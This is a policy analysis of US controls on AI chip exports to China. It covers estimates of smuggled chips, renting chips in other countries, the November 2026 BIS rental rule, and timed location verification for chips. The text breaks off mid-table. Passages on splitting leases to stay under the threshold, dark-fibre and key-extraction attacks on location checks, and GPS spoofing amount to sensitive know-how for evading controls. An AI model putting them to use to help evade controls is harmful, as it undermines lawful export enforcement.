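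Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling instead of using these sellers. Epoch AI guessed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the open market and scaled up its count to include the rest. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two counts by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the first because indictments list specific quantities. The result, 660,000, is still closer to the second count because both counts have a long tail of very high values, and a high draw from either one pulls up the average.

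Averaging the two counts also made the final range narrower than either original range. That would be fully justified only if the errors in the two counts were unrelated, but both drew much of their evidence from newspaper investigations, and they have five cases in common. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

### The share nobody detected

The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the first count. Epoch AI's text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. As a simple illustration that does not use Epoch AI's model, the 282,000 reported units would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators and reporters had detected 80% of the trade, and about 2.8 million if they had detected 10%.

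At 25%, the same sum gives 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's own first count of 530,000. The discounts explain most of the difference. If we take three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, then remove 20%, about 153,000 units remain. Dividing that by 25% gives roughly 610,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's count.

A single detection rate may also be misleading, because a scheme worth billions of dollars is more likely to attract attention than a broker selling 50 chips. If investigators have already found most of the big schemes, multiplying the two largest cases by four exaggerates the total. But the Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for about two years, and another scheme of that size, still undiscovered, would add as many as 141,000 units.

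### Estimates with shared inputs

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If the number was 140,000, smuggling would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

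Their model has two routes. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud companies acting as fronts buy large lots from manufacturers and send part of them on. Nine months later, American prosecutors described something close to the second route in the Super Micro case.

In 2023, Grunewald and Fist forecast that a concerted smuggling effort would have a 50% chance of bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Several middlemen could also have advertised the same servers.

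*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents got through in 2024 and 2025. The total adds the author's own estimate of 312,000 for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. News of the Super Micro prosecution had raised his 2025 estimate by 30%, from 240,000.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
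| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 17,500 to 780,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100. Epoch AI converted the same estimate to about 103,000 H100-equivalents, because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were from the newer Blackwell generation, a higher share than in ChinaTalk's estimate. Each Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100s, so this assumption explains much of the difference between the two totals.

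The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its number of sellers and most of its sales per seller from the CNAS model. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the Chinese market in 2024, all three are wrong in the same direction.

ChinaTalk had one separate check, in which a colleague estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models need for training and for serving users, and reached nearly the same figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But about a million of those are rented abroad, and the author calls that part the most uncertain, so a large error in the smuggling figure could easily go unnoticed in the total.

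### What customs records add

Trade statistics offer evidence that does not depend on reporters or prosecutors. Both countries should record a server shipped from Malaysia to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because a smuggler has more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. Once the chips reach China, the importer can sell them legally and has less need to disguise them. In October 2026, Malaysian officials seized 30 AI servers that had been declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

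The gap is $3.2 billion. In Epoch AI's list of cases, $2.5 billion bought 141,000 H100-equivalents from Super Micro. At the same prices and mix of chips, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000. If most of the gap is smuggling, this route alone accounts for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate, and the true total is unlikely to be far below the published range.

Part of the gap could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

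A surge in one country's trade is weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch between two countries' trade records. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, and buyers were rushing to buy before a new American rule took effect. Some of the hardware may have moved on to China, but these figures don't show how much.

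Records of individual shipments are more precise but cover very little of the trade. The shipments that C4ADS traced to China through third countries amount to only 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. One Hong Kong company handled about two thirds of that trade on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Evidence from single machines continues to appear. On 30 November 2026 a Taiwanese manufacturer traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

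Nvidia said in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*), but Jensen Huang has since conceded to the Senate that smuggling happens. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. The share of China's computing power matters more, because the controls are meant to limit what China has.

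### What buyers paid

The cost of evasion per chip, c in the formula F/n + c, should show up in black-market prices. Epoch AI notes that restricted chips can resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. The markup varies by deal. One smuggler sold about $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million, while another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a premium of 28%.

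The premium seems to have been low in 2024. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones did in the United States and arrived within weeks. They also cite a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in America. Chinese companies could still buy the H20 legally then, which would have reduced demand for smuggled chips.

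A company that pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips gets half to two thirds as many for its money. That substantially handicaps a developer spending billions of dollars, but smuggling can still be its best choice. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best AI chip of 2026. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic. Even at double the price, $80,000, it would do about 1.7 times as much of this arithmetic per dollar as the Huawei chip.

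The smuggled B300 compares less well on memory speed, which limits much inference. At normal prices it and the Huawei chip deliver the same memory speed per dollar, so a buyer who pays double for the B300 gets half as much per dollar. The premium gives Chinese companies a reason to move some of their inference to domestic chips, while smuggled ones remain attractive for training. These figures leave out Nvidia's better software, which makes its chips more attractive in practice.

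### The gap with the United States

Even with smuggled chips, China has far less computing power than the United States. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which would raise it to about 8% using Epoch AI's middle estimate, or about 12% using the top of the range. A later analysis of customs records, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, found that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself.

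The largest sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The smuggled chips are still a large amount of hardware. Epoch AI's middle estimate equals about eight sites like Horinger, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025. A Chinese company that had all of these chips could compete with a leading American laboratory. But they are divided among many buyers, and it is unclear how many of the chips work together in large clusters.

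The controls caused only part of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals under any rules. But they wanted far more than they got. By May 2026, Chinese companies had requested 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips, more than five times what Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years. Some companies may have asked for more than they expected to buy, but smuggling had evidently met only a fraction of the demand.

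### Huawei's dies and memory

Chinese chip makers also depend on foreign parts, and Huawei obtained some of these by evading the controls. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, which used shell companies to get at least two million of them. TSMC alerted the US government in October 2024. Six months later, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

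None of the smuggling estimates include these dies, because Huawei used them in its own products. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910Cs as Chinese-made, and puts their combined computing power at 700,000 H100-equivalents. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so these chips needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC's deliveries could in principle have covered all of them, although SMIC also made some.

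This one breach may therefore have given China about as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips together. If TSMC made two thirds of the dies, then on ChinaTalk's figures evasion would have supplied about half of the computing power inside China.

Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026, and it estimates that few of the chips Huawei produces that year will have Chinese HBM.

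| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese makers can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the same year. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM, because Nvidia is increasing its output and improving its chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

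The limits on Huawei come mostly from controls on memory and chipmaking machines. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. The rules on selling finished AI chips would have achieved much less if Huawei could have ordered unlimited dies and memory abroad.

### Delay against substitution

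Supporters of the controls can point to delays. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. By 2025 Chinese developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models that CNAS examined. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least a few more years.

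McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. On this view, leaks are tolerable as long as the gap remains large.

Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese chip makers customers they would not otherwise have had. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened, and that developers had begun to train models on them. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $340 million in late 2023 and $4.73 billion in late 2025, almost 14 times as much. After Washington restricted the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI chips, measured by rated computing power. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that domestic companies have largely overcome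 the restrictions.

The timing fits the critics' argument, but demand for AI chips was rising everywhere in those years, and China was already trying to replace American technology. Huawei released its rival to Nvidia's AI software in 2018, four years before the first chip controls. The Chinese government has also done much to push Nvidia out. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. In 2026 the authorities made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and they often overlook black-market imports, according to Tom's Hardware. They seem to want the companies that most need American chips to have them, while everyone else uses Chinese ones.

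Extra customers can't raise Huawei's output while it is short of memory, but they can help it improve its software, which is a more serious long-term drawback of the controls. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults for it to fix and tell it what future models will need. Nvidia built much of its lead by working with leading AI companies in this way. Epoch AI thinks the controls have started a similar process at Huawei but that its software is still years behind.

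Forecasts differ widely on when China will be able to replace foreign AI chips with its own. Futurum, a consultancy, expects foreign constraints to stop holding back China's AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 will be only 12–18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028. Epoch AI's forecast is more convincing on volume because it works out chip output from the scarce memory supply, whereas rising revenue does not show how much computing power Huawei can deliver.

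On this evidence, the controls have so far helped the United States more by delaying China than they have hurt it by speeding up China's switch to domestic chips. Chinese companies paid more for fewer chips, and the domestic replacements are still slower and scarce. The advantage will shrink if Chinese memory makers expand as planned and Huawei fixes its software. Lifting the controls would probably not reverse either development, since the Chinese government now restricts American chips itself.

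## Renting restricted chips in other countries

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in other countries that they were not allowed to buy. ChinaTalk's rough estimate of a million H100-equivalents rented abroad is higher than any of the middle estimates for smuggled chips.

### How a lease worked

A company outside China bought the chips, put them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia and sold access over the internet. The customer sent programs and data and received the results. The hardware never entered China, so the customer avoided the smuggler's markup and did not have to find someone to repair chips without Nvidia's support.

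In an early example, the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100s, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Later leases were much larger. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore, would own and run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* put the cluster's value at around $2.5 billion, 25 times the value of Aolani's existing hardware, and said it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. In total processing performance (TPP), the cluster would equal about 82,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

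The plan was lawful under the rules as people then understood them. Exports to Malaysia generally needed no licence, Aolani's holding company was in the Cayman Islands, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List. Nvidia said the rules allowed such clouds by design, and Aolani stressed that its customers had no claim to the chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance also had ordinary business reasons for computing abroad, since it earned about a quarter of its revenue outside China and had AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

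ByteDance also rented more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from the British company Nscale. Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale's filings for an American share listing did not mention ByteDance directly. A supporting document named only "Spring" as a significant customer. Spring is a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale now has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese companies, and Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300s in Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

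According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, engineers from a Chinese company reportedly travelled to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data, to develop models in data centres there and take them back to China.

### Why BIS had not required a licence

In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The main exception was for American providers who knew they were helping with missiles or chemical or biological weapons. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

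BIS wrote that opinion 13 years before the first AI chip controls, and the controls did not clearly change it. The October 2023 rule required a licence to send chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but left unclear whether serving such an entity over the internet counted. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that would have restricted these leases. BIS also warned then that training AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning made some leases riskier but did not generally ban them.

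### What the new rule requires

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the data centre does or will do so.

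The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can offer them 757 H100s before exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000. For newer chips, National Law Review says it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the threshold. The reported leases are all far larger.

| Customer | Owner and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the threshold |
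|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 82,000 | 108 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia (planned) | 6,000 GB300s | 20,000 | 27 |
| ByteDance | Indonesia (under consideration) | 7,000 B200s | 16,000 | 21 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,000 B200s | 4,500 | 6 |

The Tencent figures assume that each GB300 counts as one B300.

BIS tried to close several obvious ways round the threshold. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through Spring. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS adds together "linked data centres", and a digital link is enough to count, so an operator cannot avoid the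 threshold by spreading a lease over neighbouring buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If an operator buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs BIS's permission for the change, even if it had no part in the original export.

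Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS did not define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to read it as anything over 12,000,000 TPP.

BIS will decide on rental applications case by case, but it still presumes it will refuse to let a Chinese company buy a B200. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting the chip than of owning it. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

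The rule exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. Systems that generate text, images, video or software do not qualify. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok uses a recommender system to choose videos. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by stating that operators of recommender systems will also need a licence after 90 days.

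The exemption also requires someone to tell one kind of computing from another, which was a problem for Nvidia's mining limiter. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. The people who asked BIS for its 2009 opinion said that a cloud provider cannot see which application a customer is running.

### Licences for five more countries

The same rule introduced the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five countries. American-owned recipients are exempt only if the exporter submits monthly reports, and WilmerHale notes that American operators have no exemption from the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

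The requirement lets BIS control the growth of companies like Aolani. In October 2026 Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, more than six times the 80 megawatts it had committed to that year, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Unless the American exemption applies, suppliers will need licences to provide chips for those data centres, even if Aolani stops serving Chinese customers.

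Leasing could move to countries not on the list, as ByteDance's lease in Norway shows. In those countries, the supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and that the Commerce Department said it might use import restrictions or new licence rules to penalise governments that tolerate evasion.

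The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have never been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them.

### What a supplier can find out

The rule makes a chip supplier responsible for learning about its buyer's customers as well as the buyer. BIS expects the supplier to collect the results of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the supplier is presumed to have known of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

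This removes the advantage of not asking, but it protects less against a convincing lie. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly gave the company false records of who would use the servers, and a data centre could as easily supply a false list of customers. An operator has a reason to lie, because if it reports a large Chinese customer, it may lose that customer and its next delivery of chips. An intermediary makes the truth even harder to find, because the operator may see only a Singaporean software company and not the Chinese company that the software company is training a model for.

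A lease of thousands of chips is harder to hide because it involves contracts and payments worth many millions of dollars. Reporters learned of the Aolani and Nscale deals from company records and people who knew about them. A supplier with access to the same records should be able to discover that Spring belongs to ByteDance.

Nvidia has already become more cautious. It told customers that it would not sell chips to anyone who rents more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. For a big operator, that limit is much looser than BIS's threshold. A company with 100,000 H100s could satisfy Nvidia's condition while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, which is 65 times the threshold.

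### Dividing the work

The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer's total. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in all, without any operator reaching 12,000,000 TPP. Each operator would know only about its own part. If the customer then connected the sites to run a single job, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but the operators might not notice.

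How much it helps to rent chips at several sites depends on the work. Running a finished model is easy to split up, because each user's request can go to a different site. Small experiments are also easy to split. A large training run is harder to split, because connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside one building.

A single site just under the threshold is still useful for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would take about 2.7 times as long to do the same run. The rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once but not for how long, so a company willing to wait could train a model of that size without anyone needing a licence.

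Dividing a frontier-sized cluster is much less practical. To stay under the threshold, ByteDance would have to spread the 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia over 109 unlinked data centres. Each additional site would require its own contract and customer check, and would add to the risk of exposure. The threshold is therefore better at preventing large training clusters than at keeping Chinese companies from running models on rented chips.

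Operators also have lawful reasons to reorganise around the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Nvidia similarly designed the H20 around a published limit.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

The rule's legal basis is strongest when a supplier ships new chips, because BIS has long been able to restrict exports according to their intended use. Its authority over chips already installed abroad is less clear. BIS treats a forbidden change of use as a "transfer" within the country, even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming a power to regulate the service itself, and the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

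The doubt is stronger because BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly give it this power. WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a new law. Mike Lawler, the Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House in January 2026 that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

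BIS now also says that some past leases needed a licence. It reads the 2023 rule as having already applied whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past leases "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with an earlier Tom's Hardware report that described BIS as on board with the ByteDance lease in Malaysia, "at least for now". BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, but Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

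The rule's origins are also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. The government put the rule into effect before asking for public comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

Foreign operators may comply even if they think BIS has exceeded its powers. BIS warned that existing data centres that continue without a licence could "face future export restrictions", and a data centre that loses access to Nvidia's next generation of chips will struggle to compete. This threat gives BIS considerable influence over companies that want to expand, but less over those that already have all the chips they need.

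### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Bill Huizenga, another Republican, summed up the purpose as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

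Besides settling the question of authority, the bill could close the gap for data centres inside the United States, because its definition depends on where the user is relative to the chip and does not require the chip to have left the country.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had passed neither version by late November 2026. Scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had given the proposal new momentum, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Members of both parties wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a proposed Senate amendment that would ban some chip exports, but the House's version of the defence bill had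 no comparable provision. If this Congress ends in January without passing the Remote Access Security Act, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Cutting off a customer

Supporters of supervised leasing can reply that access to rented chips can be cut off. The United States cannot retrieve an H100 from Shenzhen, but a data centre in Malaysia can close a customer's account and rent the same chips to somebody else. Katten advises operators to include in their contracts the right to audit customers and to suspend or end the service. A ban on leasing would remove that control and might push some customers towards smugglers.

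The argument works best for running models, because a company that serves its users from rented chips needs them every day. For training, a cut-off is useful only if it comes before the run ends, because the finished model is a set of files that the customer can copy. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

BIS also cannot end a lease itself. It has to persuade or threaten the operator to close the account, and a company in Nscale's position in 2025 would have lost nearly three quarters of its revenue by doing so.

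## Checking where a chip is

Unlike a rented chip, a smuggled chip leaves the address on its export papers, and BIS often learns of the move only months later. Timed location verification would let a regulator check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Congress is close to passing a law that could make such checks compulsory, and Nvidia has started to require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

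### How a delay limits a distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends this approach in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A regulator, or a company working for it, runs "landmark" servers in data centres whose locations it knows. A landmark sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key the manufacturer installed and sends back the signature. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot collect signatures in advance and have a computer near the landmark send them.

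The delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round trip − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two thirds of its speed in empty space. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds and the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. The result is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

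The owner can make a chip look further away by holding back its answers or sending them by a roundabout route, but he can't make it look closer, because he can't remove delay. A slow answer therefore means that the owner has failed to prove the chip is outside China, which doesn't prove that it is in China.

The landmark measures only the total delay, so the regulator has to assume how much of it was processing. If the regulator subtracts 5 milliseconds and the chip needs only 1, the calculated limit is 400 km too short, which could help a cheat make the chip seem closer than it is. The safe choice is to subtract the shortest time the chip could take to sign, or nothing.

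Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so an owner with a perfect radio link from Shenzhen could in theory answer a check from Singapore in about 17 milliseconds. But a chip actually in Singapore should answer within a few milliseconds, so the regulator can set a limit well below 17.

### What precision is realistic

Internet cables do not run in straight lines, and every router adds a little delay, so the formula usually gives a distance much longer than the true one. A technical memo that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to tighten the estimate. The landmarks first time messages to one another. The distances between them are known, so these timings can be used to draw a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95% of the measurements falling within it. Each landmark then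 measures the delay to the chip about 20 times and keeps the shortest result, which is least affected by congestion. Combining the results from several landmarks narrows the chip's location to a region.

According to the memo, researchers have achieved accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Results may be worse elsewhere. In countries with less developed infrastructure, internet providers sometimes send domestic traffic through another country, which makes a nearby chip look distant. IAPS puts the accuracy at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method.

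Locating a chip to within 1,000 km is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not Taiwan from the Chinese coast. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a signal can cross it and return in about 1.3 milliseconds. The memo recommends placing landmarks more densely near such borders.

The tighter estimate is also easier to cheat. Suppose that ordinary internet traffic with a 20-millisecond round trip rarely comes from more than 1,200 km away. An owner who leases dark fibre, which is unused cable, might answer in 20 milliseconds from almost 2,000 km. The curve would wrongly place the chip within 1,200 km, but the formula's limit of 2,000 km would still hold. A regulator could use the curve to find suspicious chips and rely on the formula for proof. The memo describes dark-fibre attacks as expensive and risky, though a smuggler with thousands of chips in one building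 could spread the cost of the cable over all of them.

### When the key leaves the chip

The landmark measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. If an owner copied the key out of a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer every challenge for the chip, and the measurements would show nothing wrong. A single computer could hold thousands of such keys.

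James Petrie told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the die, where it is very small and hard to remove. That would protect it better than the Intel keys that the TEE.fail researchers extracted, as long as the chip's firmware has no flaw that leaks it.

The design also has to keep the key away from the host computer. Most AI accelerators cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor handles the network connection. The memo says this processor should only pass on messages the accelerator has signed and never be able to sign them itself.

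The landmark should do the timing, rather than the owner's equipment. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, explained how a chip that does the timing can be fooled in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. If the chip works out its position by timing a few Google servers, the owner of a private data centre can set up machines that impersonate those servers, and the chip will calculate that it is near the real ones. Best proposes that the chip verify each server's identity.

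### GPS, site visits and sworn statements

A GPS receiver can fix a position to within 3 to 100 metres, which is far more precise than timing. But satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS notes that faking them costs about $200. Internet addresses and nearby Wi-Fi signals can also indicate a location, but the owner can falsify these too.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the options by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timed checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspecting chips by post or video did not, and neither did inventory-tracking software. He added that the team had simulated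 more than 10 million combinations of costs and conditions, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks.

| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
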